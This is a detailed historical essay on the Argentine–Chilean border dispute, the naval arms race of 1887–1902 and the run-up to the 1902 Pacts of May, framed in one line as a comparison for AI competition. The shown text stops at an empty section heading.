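# The Pacts of May of 1902: how Argentina and Chile ended their naval race, and what the case suggests for AI competition

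## Two republics and an uncertain border, 1856 to 1895

The Pacts of May are the agreements that Argentina and Chile signed in Santiago on 28 May 1902, together with the acts that completed them. The two countries had come close to war over their border and had been ordering warships from Europe to keep up with each other. In the Pacts they agreed to submit to arbitration, buy no new warships for five years and give up ships that European yards were still building for them. Britain helped persuade the two governments to negotiate, arbitrated the border dispute, took formal control of the unfinished ships and bought two of them. The Pacts contain one of the earliest modern agreements to limit navies. Their arbitration treaty still bound both countries in 1965, when Britain took up a dispute over another stretch of the border, in the case that led to the *Award of Her Majesty Queen Elizabeth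 II*. The Pacts are also a useful comparison for today's competition in AI, because two rivals stopped a race with an outsider's help while settling the underlying dispute.

The Government of Argentina's *A Short Reply to the Chilian Statement* (1902) lists the subjects of the May agreements as arbitration, arms limitation and the marking out of the frontier. The frontier was by far the oldest of these problems.

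### Borders inherited from Spain

Neither republic had a surveyed border when it broke away from Spain. Like their neighbours, both accepted in principle that a new state inherited the limits its Spanish administrative district had in 1810, a doctrine called *uti possidetis juris*. In the *Case Concerning the Beagle Channel* (1977), a court of arbitration noted that the old district lines were often vague and that nobody had ever fixed them on the ground in remote regions. Argentina and Chile each relied on the doctrine to claim most of the land east of the Andes and south of the Río Negro, down to Tierra del Fuego. Chile built a fort on the Strait of Magellan in 1843, and Argentina protested in 1847.

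In August 1855 the two governments signed a treaty of friendship and commerce that postponed the border question. It took effect the following April and is usually dated 1856. In Article 39 they recognised the borders of 1810 without defining them, agreed to discuss the open questions later and peacefully, and promised to submit any they could not settle to arbitration by a friendly nation. Either side could later withdraw from the commercial clauses, but not from Article 39.

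Arbitration is the most binding way for an outside party to help in such a quarrel, because the two sides agree in advance to accept the outsider's decision. In mediation, the outsider proposes terms that either side may refuse. An outsider who lends good offices only helps bring the two sides to negotiate.

Argentina and Chile had promised to arbitrate almost half a century before the Pacts of May. But they had named no arbitrator and set no deadline, so a government that doubted it would win could put off arbitration by continuing to negotiate. Negotiations failed in 1865, 1872 and 1873, as did proposals for arbitration in 1874.

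Meanwhile each government tried to show that it ruled the Patagonian coast. Argentine consuls licensed foreign ships to load guano there, and Chilean warships seized them. One of these ships, the French barque *Jeanne Amélie*, sank in a storm in 1876 after its capture. In October 1878, after Argentina and Chile had withdrawn their legations, the Chilean gunboat *Magallanes* seized an American ship, the *Devonshire*, south of the Santa Cruz river. President Nicolás Avellaneda sent Argentine warships to the Santa Cruz and later told his Congress that the affair had become a question of honour that could end in war. Chile released the *Devonshire* in November. In December negotiators signed an agreement that again relied on arbitration, but the press attacked it and it soon collapsed.

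### The War of the Pacific and the treaty of 1881

Within months Chile was at war with Peru and Bolivia. It won the War of the Pacific (1879 to 1883) and took their nitrate-rich provinces on the coast of the Atacama Desert. Argentina stayed neutral, though Chileans had good reason to doubt that it would. Peru and Bolivia had signed a secret alliance against Chile in February 1873, and that September the Argentine president, Domingo Faustino Sarmiento, asked the Chamber of Deputies for permission to join it. The deputies agreed by 48 votes to 18 and approved a credit of six million pesos for military spending. The Senate postponed its decision while Chile was taking delivery of two new ironclads (steam warships with iron armour), and Argentina never signed.

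By the 1890s heavier and more specialised ships had replaced the ironclad. A battleship carried the biggest guns and the thickest armour. An armoured cruiser was a large, fast warship with side armour, lighter than a battleship. Both countries would order several armoured cruisers. The dreadnought, a type of battleship introduced in 1906, made earlier battleships obsolete. It enters this history only after the Pacts.

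When Chile signed a boundary treaty with Argentina in Buenos Aires in July 1881, it had beaten the main Peruvian armies but had not yet made peace with Peru. Argentine troops had been pushing into northern Patagonia since 1878. Bernardo de Irigoyen, who negotiated for Argentina, told his Congress that the treaty rested on a compromise. The Government of Chile later quoted this remark against Argentina in its *Statement presented on behalf of Chile in reply to the Argentine Report* (1901). The terms were indeed a compromise. Argentina got Patagonia east of the Andes, and Chile got the land along the Strait of Magellan, the western part of Tierra del Fuego and the islands south of the Beagle Channel. Nobody was to fortify the strait, and ships of all nations could use it. Under Article 6, any further question would go to a friendly power, and the boundary in the treaty would remain "immovable".

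For most of its length, however, that boundary was defined only in writing. Article 1 made the Andes the border from the north down to the 52nd parallel. In the English version that Argentina used, which the United Nations prints in *The Cordillera of the Andes Boundary Case (Argentina, Chile)* (1902), the line runs "along the most elevated crests of said Cordilleras that may divide the waters" and passes between the slopes on either side. Two experts, one from each country, would settle any doubt about valleys where the mountains forked and the water-parting (the line between rivers flowing to the Atlantic and those flowing to the Pacific) was unclear. If the experts disagreed, the governments would choose a third.

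### One sentence, two borders

The Andes can be pictured as a long wall running from north to south, with the Pacific to the west and the Argentine plains to the east. Rain on the western face runs to the Pacific, and rain on the eastern face runs towards the Atlantic. The sentence in the treaty works well for a range like this, because a line along the top of the wall follows both the highest ground and the water-parting, and never crosses a river.

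If the wall had deep gaps, and the ground east of it sloped down toward it from a row of low hills on the plain, a stream rising in those hills would flow west through a gap to the Pacific. The top of the wall would not have moved, but the water-parting would now run along the hills. The belt of land between the wall and the hills would be Argentine if the border followed the crests and Chilean if it followed the water-parting.

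In the northern part of the border, the line of crests and the water-parting agreed fairly well, but in much of Patagonia they did not. When the two countries' experts compared their lists in 1898, they had placed the border in the same positions from Mount Tres Cruces, near 27° south, to Mount Perihueico, near 40°. Between 41° and 52°, the British tribunal of 1902 found scattered peaks, many valleys cutting across the range, and a water-parting that often lay east of the highest summits, sometimes on quite low ground facing the pampas. *Agua y límites. Chile y Argentina en el tratado de 1902* (Manzano Iturra, 2025) has the two lines separating further north, at Antuco, near 37°. The difference matters less than it seems, because some of the tallest volcanoes around Antuco stand apart from the main ridge, and even Argentina wanted the border to follow the ridge rather than zigzag between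 isolated peaks.

The land between the two lines was valuable. The Pacific side of southern Patagonia has little but channels, fjords and ice, but Manzano Iturra describes large lakes and sheltered valleys on the inland side, where people could farm, graze animals and found towns. Chile would get more of this land if the border followed the water-parting, and Argentina would get more if it followed the crests.

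Each government could read Article 1 as supporting its own border. The only authentic text is the Spanish, which refers to the crests *que dividan las aguas*, with the verb in the subjunctive. The Government of Chile's *Appendix to the Statement presented on behalf of Chile* (1902) gives the phrase as summits "which divide the waters"; Argentina preferred "that may divide the waters". Chile held that the border followed the crests that divide the waters of the continent, wherever they stand. Argentina held that it followed the main chain of the Andes, and that the division of the waters helped surveyors find the exact edge of that chain. The line also had to pass between the *vertientes*, which Chile translated as sources of streams and Argentina as slopes.

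Neither reading fits the treaty well. The Government of Argentina's *Argentine-Chilian Boundary* (1900) objected that Chile's line came down from the mountains to low hills, gentle rises in the plain and even marshes, an odd course for a border that Article 1 places in the Andes. Argentina's line stayed in the mountains, but it crossed every river that broke through them, and at those crossings it did not divide the waters. The words "main chain" also do not appear in the treaty of 1881. Chile's line had one practical merit, which its expert, Diego Barros Arana, pressed hard. A surveyor could find it without an exact map by watching which way the water ran. In answer, the Argentine explorer Francisco Moreno suggested that many Patagonian lakes now draining to the Pacific had drained to the Atlantic until glacial debris dammed them, so the present water-parting was something of an accident.

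To explain why experienced negotiators signed such a sentence, the tribunal said that people knew little of the south in 1881 and may well have expected the crests and the water-parting to coincide there as they did in the north. Geographers had encouraged that belief. Sagredo Baeza (2016), in *Territorio y saber en disputa. La controversia limítrofe chileno-argentina sobre los Andes*, traces it to the French geographer Philippe Buache, who taught in the eighteenth century that continental water-partings always follow the highest summits. But Sagredo Baeza also shows that ignorance cannot fully explain the wording. The naturalist Ignacio Domeyko had climbed Antuco in 1845 and written that the water-parting lay well to the east of the great volcanoes, and an American naval officer, J. M. Gilliss, reported much the same in 1855. Sagredo Baeza counts four possible borders in the one sentence: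 the range itself, its highest summits, the water-parting and the line between the *vertientes*.

The Chilean government's account of the talks suggests compromise rather than error. According to that account, the negotiators of 1876 had two rules to choose from, the highest summits and the water-parting, and in 1877 they chose one. The two governments later disagreed about which. Chile was a party to the case, but its account is hard to reconcile with the idea that the negotiators thought the two rules were the same. They probably knew that the crests and the water-parting could differ in places, but not that they differed over some eleven degrees of latitude. The arrangement for experts supports this interpretation, since it suits a few difficult valleys rather than a whole region.

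### Marking the line

Demarcation, marking on the ground a border that exists on paper, began slowly. The governments did not sign a convention to appoint the two experts, each with five assistants, until 1888. When a joint party placed the first landmark in the Andes in April 1892, the Argentine expert refused to sign the record without a new survey.

A protocol of 1 May 1893 was supposed to remove such difficulties. The two governments repeated the sentence of 1881 as the "invariable rule" for the experts. They added that Chile could claim no point on the Atlantic coast and Argentina none on the Pacific, a principle often shortened to "Chile on the Pacific, Argentina on the Atlantic". Without this principle, a border along the crests could have given Argentina a harbour near the 52nd parallel, where the mountains run down among inlets of the Pacific. The protocol reserved the shores of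 those inlets for Chile.

The protocol worsened the dispute over the interior because it gave each side new arguments. It granted Argentina all lands and waters east of the line of crests, including "parts of rivers", and Argentine lawyers argued that a country could own part of a river only if the border cut across it. The protocol also referred to the "main chain" of the Andes, a phrase absent from the 1881 treaty. Chile answered that the phrase was only a passing name for the line defined in 1881, and that Article 10 of the protocol left the spirit of the treaty intact.

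In September 1895 the governments tried to keep the surveyors moving. If a joint party could not agree on a landmark, it would draw a plan, send the question up to the experts and carry on from the next point. If the experts could not agree either, the question would pass to the governments. This was a sensible way to finish the easy stretches, but it left the hardest disagreements to the politicians.

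### The Pacific question

Those politicians also had to think about Peru and Bolivia. Chile had won its northern war but had not settled all the disputes over the land it had taken, which were known as the Pacific question. In the Treaty of Ancón of 1883, Peru permanently ceded the province of Tarapacá. Chile would administer Tacna and Arica until a plebiscite, which could take place from 1894, according to the article *Chilean–Peruvian territorial dispute*. The two countries never held it, and they divided the provinces only in 1929. Bolivia had lost its whole coast and had signed only a truce, in 1884. It signed a final treaty with Chile in 1904, according to HistoryCentral's *Settlement of Tacna Arica Question*.

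Argentina gained a direct stake in the outcome of the War of the Pacific through the Puna de Atacama, a high, dry plateau between about 23° and 27° south. Chile had occupied the plateau during the war and regarded it as conquered land, while Bolivia still considered it Bolivian. In an 1889 treaty, Bolivia passed its claim to Argentina, which in return gave up its own claim to the Bolivian district of Tarija. Benedetti (2005), in *La Puna de Atacama como construcción geopolítica (1879-1900)*, therefore treats the drawing of Argentina's northern border as a product of the war. The plateau remained in dispute until 1899, when a commission of one Argentine, one Chilean and the United States minister in Buenos Aires, William Buchanan, divided it. According to the Argentine government, Argentina received eleven-twelfths of it.

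Until then, the Puna linked Chile's border dispute with Argentina to its disputes with Peru and Bolivia. Argentina held a title from Bolivia to land that Chile had taken from Bolivia. Peru and Bolivia had little hope of recovering their provinces alone, but they might with Argentina's help, and Chileans remembered the vote of 1873. A quarrel over a Patagonian valley could therefore reopen the war in the north and leave Chile facing enemies along almost its entire land border.

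## The naval race and an arbitration that did not stop it, 1887 to 1901

A war over the border would have depended on ships. Bóveda's *Las maniobras navales de 1902* explains that the Andes stood between the two armies and neither country had railways along the frontier, so both governments needed a fleet to carry troops to the fighting and supply them. In the mid-1880s Chile had a much stronger fleet. Luis Cáceres, in a chapter of Garay Vera and Tapia Figueroa's *Las relaciones internacionales regionales de Chile hacia 1904* (2021), puts the displacement of Chile's main warships in 1885 at 11,500 tons and that of Argentina's at 5,800. (Displacement is the weight of water a ship pushes aside, and navies use it to measure a warship's size.) Most of the Argentine ships were suited to rivers rather than the open sea.

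### The orders

The Chilean budget of 1887 included £3,129,500 for the battleship *Capitán Prat*, two protected cruisers and two torpedo gunboats. A protected cruiser had an armoured deck over its engines and magazines but no armour on its sides. President José Manuel Balmaceda said Chile needed a squadron to keep the place it had won in the Pacific. Argentina saw the programme as more threatening, especially as Chile was also buying enough rifles and field guns for an army of 80,000. It ordered two small battleships the next year and two protected cruisers soon after.

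The table lists the larger ships, with their approximate displacements, under the years given in Robert Scheina's *Latin America: A Naval History* (1987).

| Year | Chile | Argentina |
|---|---|---|
| 1887 | *Capitán Prat*, battleship, 6,900 tons; *Presidente Errázuriz* and *Presidente Pinto*, protected cruisers, 2,100 tons each | |
| 1888 | | *Libertad* and *Independencia*, small battleships, 2,300 tons each |
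| 1890–91 | | *Veinticinco de Mayo* and *Nueve de Julio*, protected cruisers, 3,500 tons each |
| 1892 | *Blanco Encalada*, protected cruiser, 4,400 tons | |
| 1893–94 | | *Buenos Aires*, protected cruiser, 4,800 tons |
| 1895 | *Esmeralda*, armoured cruiser, 7,000 tons; *Ministro Zenteno*, protected cruiser, 3,450 tons | *Garibaldi*, armoured cruiser, 6,900 tons |
| 1896 | *O'Higgins*, armoured cruiser, 8,500 tons | *San Martín*, armoured cruiser, 6,900 tons |
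| 1897 | | *Pueyrredón*, armoured cruiser, 6,900 tons |
| 1898 | | *General Belgrano*, armoured cruiser, 6,900 tons |

Two events in the early 1890s made the Chilean government more willing to spend on arms. In the civil war of 1891, the navy sided with Congress against Balmaceda and won, and an admiral, Jorge Montt, became president. Then, in January 1892, Chile came close to war with the United States over the deaths in Valparaíso of sailors from the American cruiser *Baltimore*. The Argentine foreign minister, Estanislao Zeballos, told the American minister in Buenos Aires that Argentina would send food to American forces if they took the port of Antofagasta. According to Cáceres, he wanted southern Chile in return. Zeballos also passed on an inventory of the Chilean army's guns and rifles. The Chilean government later learned of his part in the affair, which gave it new reason to think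 that Argentina would join in if Chile came into conflict with another country.

The purchases grew larger in the mid-1890s. Chile sold an old cruiser in 1894 to help pay for a new one, and by Cáceres's count it ordered fourteen vessels during 1895 for £1,876,000, more than it had ever bought at once. They included two armoured cruisers, four destroyers and six torpedo boats. Argentina turned to Italy, where the Ansaldo yard in Genoa was building a class of armoured cruisers for the Italian navy. Julio Argentino Roca, a former president who would soon return to office, used his influence to get the first of them, the *Garibaldi*, while it was still being built. Argentina kept the Italian name as thanks. By the end of 1898 it had four ships of the class.

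### Why tonnage misleads

Bóveda reports that at the end of 1897 the Argentine navy had 39,510 tons of fighting and auxiliary ships and the Chilean navy had 41,672, which made the fleets almost equal. Cáceres counts only the main warships, torpedo gunboats and destroyers, and gives Chile 34,884 tons and Argentina 26,274 for the same year, a Chilean lead of about a third. Both comparisons are reasonable, and the difference depends on whether the total includes ships such as transports and old gunboats.

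Small vessels caused a further difficulty, because a fleet with more torpedo boats could threaten a heavier one, at least near a coast. At the end of 1897 Chile had 4,132 tons of torpedo craft and Argentina had 2,118, both small totals beside a single armoured cruiser. But during the civil war of 1891, two Chilean gunboats of about 750 tons each had attacked the ironclad *Blanco Encalada*, of some 3,500 tons, and sunk it with a torpedo. Lacoste, in *Chile y Argentina al borde de la guerra (1881-1902)*, notes that it was the first armoured ship lost to a self-propelled torpedo.

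A ton of old ironclad was also worth less in battle than a ton of new cruiser. Armour and guns were improving so fast that a ship could lose much of its value within ten years. Experts also do not always agree on a ship's type. Scheina lists the second *Blanco Encalada*, which Chile ordered to replace the lost ironclad, as a protected cruiser. Cáceres describes it as an armoured cruiser because the builders changed the hull while finishing it. By Cáceres's count, Chile led Argentina three to two in armoured cruisers in mid-1898, but if Scheina is right, they had two each.

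Argentina also had trouble finding crews. When the *Garibaldi* reached Argentina on the last day of 1896, more than 300 of the 573 men aboard were foreigners. Argentina had few seafaring towns and a small merchant fleet, and its factories and farms paid better than the navy. Martín Rivadavia, who ran the Argentine naval commission in Europe, tried to hire torpedo specialists from the Austrian navy and found that they wanted to be paid at Chilean rates. He noted, however, that Chile was also short of men and was hiring British reserve officers to navigate its ships. Argentina introduced naval conscription in September 1900. Even so, its navy minister told Congress in 1902 that finding crews would be the most serious problem in a war, since in peacetime the navy could keep at most half the men it needed in service. Chile had the advantage of officers and sailors who had fought in the War of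 the Pacific.

Comparisons with other countries need the same care. Lacoste credits each navy with 100,000 tons in 1900, or 33 kilograms of warship per person in Chile and 22 in Argentina, against 26 in Britain. By that measure, Chile was the most heavily armed naval power in the world. But Lacoste's total is more than twice the 42,254 tons that Cáceres gives for Chile's main warships, and his list of Argentine purchases includes two transports of 8,700 tons each and two cruisers launched only in 1902. With Cáceres's figure, Chile had about 14 kilograms per person, roughly the same as France. This was still a very large amount for a country of three million people that built none of its own large warships.

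### Who was answering whom

The two navies grew together, and people at the time had little doubt that each was reacting to the other, but individual orders are harder to explain this way. In the clearest case, in April 1892, the Chilean government was satisfied with its fleet and turned down a good offer from the British firm Armstrong for a protected cruiser. New Argentine ships were arriving, and before the end of the year Chile ordered a cruiser from Armstrong. But Chile was also replacing the ironclad it had lost the year before, and might have ordered the cruiser anyway.

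Cáceres presents the large Chilean programme of 1895 as a reply to the *Buenos Aires* and the *Garibaldi*. The dates only partly support this, because Chile ordered the *Esmeralda* in May, before Argentina completed its purchase of the *Garibaldi* on 14 July. But the Chilean minister in Buenos Aires had been reporting on Argentine plans for a large armoured ship since 1893, so Chile may have been responding to a ship that Argentina did not yet own.

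The sequence of events in 1896 is also uncertain. Scheina dates both the Chilean order for the *O'Higgins* and the Argentine order for the *San Martín* to April, and concludes that they came too close together to tell which government was responding to the other, or whether either was. The historian Jonathan Grant thinks Argentina may have moved first to gain a definite lead. Cáceres, however, dates the order for the *O'Higgins* to December 1895, which would mean Chile ordered first, by four months.

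The race makes more sense as action and reaction over several years than from one order to the next. A large warship took two years or more to build, so each government had to plan against the fleet it expected its rival to have. Either could also shorten the wait by buying a ship that a yard had already started for another customer or without a buyer. Argentina got the *Garibaldi* this way, and Chile got the *Ministro Zenteno*, which Brazil had ordered. Because of such purchases, neither navy could ever be sure that its list of ships under construction for the other was complete.

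Both governments could honestly describe much of what they bought as defensive. Argentina acquired sixteen torpedo boats in 1890 and 1891 to stop an enemy from blockading the River Plate, and Chile wanted to protect its position in the Pacific. Garay (2012), in *Las carreras armamentistas navales entre Argentina, Chile y Brasil (1891-1923)*, applies the security dilemma, in which the weapons one country buys to feel safe make its neighbour feel less safe, so both spend more without gaining security. Garay also gives weight to prestige, since a modern fleet was a mark of standing among nations. By the end of the decade, responding to the other side's purchases had become open policy. According to Lacoste, Roca said in 1900 that if Chile bought one ship, Argentina would buy two.

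### Paying for it

Neither country could build such ships, but both had exports that Europe wanted. Chile taxed nitrate from the provinces it had taken from Peru and Bolivia, and Argentina sold grain and cattle. This income paid for part of the fleets directly and made European banks willing to lend. Argentina spent £4,534,800 on ships between 1890 and 1898, even though its debts had nearly brought down one of London's leading banks in the Baring crisis of 1890.

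Historians disagree about how much of the money for Argentina's naval spending came from abroad. Bóveda stresses easy credit from European banks, while Cáceres thinks Argentina relied mainly on borrowing at home. At the end of 1899 the country owed about 345 million pesos abroad and 196 million at home, but these totals cover railways and much else besides warships, so they don't show how the warships were funded. The debt was already a heavy burden on the government. In December 1896 Rivadavia had written to Roca that Argentina did not intend to buy any more ships and could not have found a peso for them if it did. Export earnings and new loans soon provided the money, and Argentina bought two more cruisers.

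Chile ran into difficulty sooner. Early in April 1896 its foreign minister, Adolfo Guerrero, wrote that Chile could not go on spending at its present rate and that even war would be preferable. He thought Argentina would not start one, because it expected to lose in the field but knew that in a contest of spending "Chile will burst first". Two years later the Chilean finance minister could not raise a new loan in Europe. Garay describes how the minister borrowed £400,000 from the Bank of Tarapacá and passed it off as a domestic transaction to protect the country's credit. Lenders feared a war, and each new warship gave them more reason to, so borrowing also became more expensive. Couyoumdjian, in *Venta de los blindados Constitución y Libertad*, records a later loan of £500,000 through the same bank at 7 per cent, compared with little more than 5 per cent in London in 1896.

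The manufacturers could sell to both sides. Armstrong built cruisers for Chile and the *Buenos Aires* for Argentina, and one of its subsidiaries supplied the guns for the Italian-built ships. Krupp sold field guns to both armies, which also carried Mauser rifles of the same calibre. Chile's German military adviser, Emil Körner, had insisted on the shared calibre, and Cáceres suspects that he wanted Chilean troops to be able to fire captured Argentine ammunition.

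### An arbitrator, and a war scare

Guerrero turned to arbitration because of the cost. On 17 April 1896 the two governments signed an agreement in Santiago that named Britain as arbitrator for the border. Their promise of 1856 had not named an arbitrator. Britain would decide any disagreement between the experts that the governments could not settle. Either government could apply to Britain on its own sixty days after a disagreement. The agreement did not cover the disputed Puna de Atacama in the north.

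But arbitration could begin only after the experts had finished comparing their lines, so a government could delay it by letting its expert work slowly. The agreement also did not cover armaments. Eight days after it was signed, Argentina signed the contract in Rome for the *San Martín*.

Over the next two years Chile pressed for the experts to finish and Argentina held back. Cáceres, who works mainly from Chilean archives, believes, as Chilean officials did at the time, that Argentina was waiting for its new cruisers so that it could negotiate the border directly from a position of strength. In July 1898 the *O'Higgins* arrived and gave Chile the stronger fleet, with 38,610 tons of front-line ships to Argentina's 34,500. Two more Argentine cruisers, the *Pueyrredón* and the *Belgrano*, would reverse that advantage within weeks of their arrival in the northern autumn. On 5 August the Chilean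 minister in Buenos Aires, Joaquín Walker Martínez, wrote home that Chile was sure to win a war at that point. In three months the odds at sea would be against Chile, and the snow protecting its land border would have melted.

The most dangerous effect of the race was that each expected delivery of ships gave the country about to fall behind a reason to fight before the ships arrived. Chile had already put its mobilisation plan into effect in June, and by the end of August its army had trained more than 70,000 men of the national guard. Chile had about 400 modern guns to Argentina's 270.

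In early September the experts, Diego Barros Arana for Chile and Francisco Moreno for Argentina, ended their talks without agreeing on the line through Patagonia. The dispute passed to the Chilean foreign minister, Admiral Juan José Latorre, and the Argentine minister in Santiago, Norberto Piñero. Latorre wanted Britain to have full authority over every stretch on which the experts differed. Piñero avoided answering. On 19 September Latorre told him that without a clear and prompt reply he would suspend the talks and deliver a formal note, in practice the last step before a declaration of war. On 21 September Argentina accepted, and the two governments signed documents in Santiago agreeing to send Britain their differences over the border from just south of the Puna down to the 52nd parallel. People in both countries celebrated when the newspapers printed the terms.

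Cáceres considers this a success for deterrence, and the timing supports him, since Argentina gave way while Chile was still ahead at sea. But Chile was asking for something Argentina had already promised in 1896. It did not demand that Argentina accept the water-parting as the border, so Argentina could agree without humiliation. By the end of the year, new cruisers had put Argentina's fleet ahead by 48,300 tons to 38,610, yet Argentina continued with the arbitration, which counts against the idea that it was only waiting for naval superiority.

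In November the ministers of both countries in London formally asked Britain to take the case.

### The Strait and the Puna

The Puna dispute remained, and the governments dealt with it much faster. In mid-February 1899 Roca, who had begun his second term as president the previous October, met President Federico Errázuriz of Chile aboard ship in the Strait of Magellan. It was the first meeting between presidents of the two countries. They signed nothing, but Cáceres thinks they probably agreed informally to stop buying warships, because neither country ordered any for some time afterwards. The Chilean historian Oscar Espinosa Moraga goes further, saying they agreed on the outline of an arms treaty. No document confirms this. Both governments had just taken delivery of expensive ships and were short of money, which would explain the pause by itself. The build-up on land continued. In March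 the Chilean war minister read a report of large Argentine purchases in Germany, including 40,000 rifles and 180 field and mountain guns, most of which Argentina had ordered during the crisis. Chile received 24 more batteries of artillery that year.

Talks on the Puna opened in Buenos Aires on 1 March. When delegates from the two countries failed to agree on a line, the decision went to the three-man commission. Buchanan, the American minister, had the deciding vote wherever the Argentine and Chilean members disagreed, and Couyoumdjian treats the result as essentially his. The commission fixed the line on 24 March, according to the United Nations' *Reports of International Arbitral Awards* (2016), ending a dispute that had helped bring the two countries close to war. Argentina received most of the plateau, but Chile accepted the decision.

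### Buying again

The British tribunal first met three days later, on 27 March 1899, and decided to begin by hearing oral statements from both sides. In December it asked Argentina for a printed case, which appeared in 1900, and the Chilean reply followed in 1901. The minutes of the Tribunal of Arbitration (1902) cover only nine meetings between March 1899 and November 1902. At the end of 1901, nobody had yet inspected the disputed land for the tribunal. The mountains were badly mapped, so a quick decision might well have been a poor one. But the delay left both governments unsure for years who would get land that their citizens were already using.

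Both countries moved into that land while they waited. An Argentine detachment took up a post at Huahum, at the western end of Lake Lácar, and Argentine troops advanced as far as the shore of Lake Pirihueico. Chile protested. Lake Lácar drains west to the Pacific, so a border along the water-parting would have made it Chilean. Argentina, in turn, complained about paths that Chileans were cutting through disputed valleys in Patagonia. Each government suspected the other of trying to occupy land before the arbitrator could award it. Both had a motive to do so, because an arbitrator might hesitate to give an established settlement to another country.

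On 29 December 1900 Carlos Concha, the Chilean minister in Buenos Aires, and Amancio Alcorta, the Argentine foreign minister, signed a protocol to end this. Both governments promised to prevent any act that might distort the pending award or cause fresh agitation. The rule was sensible, but the Concha-Alcorta protocol included no map of who held what and no outsider to judge whether a patrol had broken the rule. During 1901 Chileans reported further Argentine incursions, this time by police in Última Esperanza, a district of pasture and Pacific inlets near the 52nd parallel. Newspapers in both capitals treated each report as proof of bad faith.

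The old fear of a wider war also returned. At the Pan-American conference that opened in Mexico in October 1901, Argentina sided with Peru and Bolivia in supporting compulsory arbitration of past as well as future conflicts. This would have exposed Chile's conquests in the War of the Pacific to an outside decision, and Chile worked with Colombia to block it. Chile was willing to let Britain draw its border with Argentina but not to reopen the Pacific question, so even a perfect British award would not have settled that disagreement.

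Chile then looked for ships it could have at once. It offered the United States well over the normal price for two large warships of the *Indiana* class, but Washington did not want to take sides. Chile did buy the *Chacabuco*, an unsold Armstrong protected cruiser of about 4,500 tons launched in 1898, and it ordered three destroyers in Britain. Couyoumdjian dates the cruiser's purchase to 1900, while Scheina and Cáceres place it in 1901. If Couyoumdjian is right, the pause in naval orders after the meeting in the Strait lasted less than two years.

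On either date, Chile bought the cruiser while the arbitration it had threatened war to obtain was already under way, and it was not trying to escape the case. Arbitration gave both countries a way to settle the border, but no assurance about what the other would do before the award or if it lost. A government that trusted the British tribunal completely could still want a stronger fleet in case its neighbour rejected the result. The agreements of 1896 and 1898 did not limit what either country could buy, and Roca had promised two ships for every Chilean one. On 23 December 1901 Argentina ordered two more armoured cruisers from Ansaldo, and within weeks Chile was preparing to order two battleships.

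## From near war to a bargain, December 1901 to May 1902

The two cruisers that Argentina ordered in Genoa, the *Moreno* and the *Rivadavia*, were improved versions of the *Garibaldi*, at nearly 8,000 tons each. Chile's two battleships, the *Constitución* and the *Libertad*, would displace 11,800 tons each and carry four 10-inch guns. According to Couyoumdjian, the Chilean Congress authorised the purchase in a secret law of January 1902. In February the government ordered the *Constitución* from Armstrong and the *Libertad* from Vickers, both British firms. Each yard had eighteen months to deliver.

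Historians disagree about which country started this round. Lacoste puts the Argentine contract before the Chilean ones, and Bóveda's date for it, 23 December 1901, supports that order. Couyoumdjian writes that Argentina ordered its cruisers in response to learning of Chile's battleships. Bóveda also describes the cruisers as Roca's reply to the battleships, in keeping with his promise to double whatever Chile did. But a contract signed in December could not have been a reply to orders placed the following February.

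Argentina may have signed first and still been reacting to Chilean plans. In September 1901 Admiral Luis Uribe had published a sketch of a 10,000-ton warship much like the two that Chile later bought. On 30 November the Chilean cabinet resolved to buy six cruisers as soon as possible and at any price, but it never bought them. It is also possible that the Italian navy placed the order of 23 December and Argentina took over the contract in 1902, as one version of the ships' history has it. That would fit Couyoumdjian's account. A telegram from Buenos Aires on 22 March 1902 still described Argentina as negotiating for the ships, although its sender had a reason to make the deal sound easy to cancel. Even if Couyoumdjian is right about the sequence, Chile was trying to catch up. Its fleet about equalled Argentina's in tonnage, but Argentina had four modern armoured ships to Chile's two.

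More orders were likely to follow. When Chile complained to Italy about the sale, the Italian government offered to sell Chile similar ships. Argentina began to consider buying two 16,000-ton battleships. The ships already on order would also have revived the temptation, present in 1898, to fight before the naval balance shifted. By Lacoste's estimate, the fleets were roughly equal in May 1902. Argentina would have led in 1903, when its cruisers arrived, and Chile in 1904, when its battleships did.

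### Manoeuvres in the River Plate

At home, Argentina was also preparing for war. It adopted compulsory army service at the end of 1901, and early in 1902 it put its fleet on a war footing for sixty days and called up the naval reserve for the first time. The manoeuvres that followed were the largest the Argentine navy had ever held. The navy minister, Onofre Betbeder, had part of the fleet play an enemy trying to blockade the River Plate and bombard Buenos Aires. Commodore Manuel José García Mansilla led the attack with seven large ships. Captain Valentín Feilberg defended the river with 22 torpedo boats and three destroyers. The navy also tested electrical and mechanical mines there for the first time.

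The mock blockade lasted from 15 to 19 February, and García Mansilla reported that he had carried out his plan without meeting any obstacle. Bóveda doesn't believe this, having compared it with the captains' reports and the memoirs of a torpedo-boat commander. On the night of 17 February, the torpedo boat *Buchardo* got close enough to the flagship, the *Patria*, to have sunk it. The captain of the *Almirante Brown* counted 36 attacks on his ship, five of them successful. The torpedo boats did this even though the rules required them to keep their lamps lit under covers, which the wind kept blowing open.

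Either result was awkward for the government. If the attackers had won, a Chilean fleet might be able to bombard the capital. If the defenders had won, cheap torpedo boats could beat the kind of ship on which Argentina had spent heavily. García Mansilla hoped never to face the problem. In a war with Chile, he planned to win a decisive battle far to the south, off Santa Cruz, and he expected an attack on the River Plate only if he lost that battle.

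### Chile runs out of credit

Chile had ordered its battleships before it had the money for them. Together they cost about £2.1 million, which the government meant to borrow. The price of Chilean bonds abroad had fallen since the failed search for a loan in 1898, and the £500,000 that Chile had borrowed at 7 per cent would have covered less than half the price of one battleship.

Some German banks then seem to have agreed to lend, provided that their adviser in Valparaíso, Herman Fischer, approved. Couyoumdjian writes that Fischer stopped the loan by advising the banks to refuse, because he expected Chile to spend the money on arms and thought that more arms would make war more likely. In April 1902 the government told Congress that it could not find a loan on reasonable terms and asked for permission to use the conversion fund, the reserve Chile kept so that it could one day exchange its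 paper money for gold again. Chile could still pay for the battleships, but only by weakening its currency, and it could spend the reserve only once.

Argentina was in less trouble, but it was not comfortable. Roca said that a war would leave the Chileans naked and the Argentines in their underwear. William Paine Lord, the American minister in Buenos Aires, reported in 1902 that neither country could borrow abroad without paying high interest and giving guarantees (quoted in Páramo de Isleño, *Un centenario*). The only alternative was taxation, and both governments already taxed almost everything they could. Business was slow, jobs were scarce and bankruptcies were frequent. Carlos Pellegrini, a former president, estimated in 1901 that Argentina had spent 100 million pesos on arms.

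A shortage of money alone does not explain why the two governments stopped buying arms in 1902, because they had also been short of money in 1896 and 1898 and had found ways to keep buying. This time, an adviser to Chile's possible lenders gave the arms purchases themselves as his reason to refuse a loan. A settlement with Argentina was therefore also the best way for Chile to restore its credit.

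### A banker's telegram

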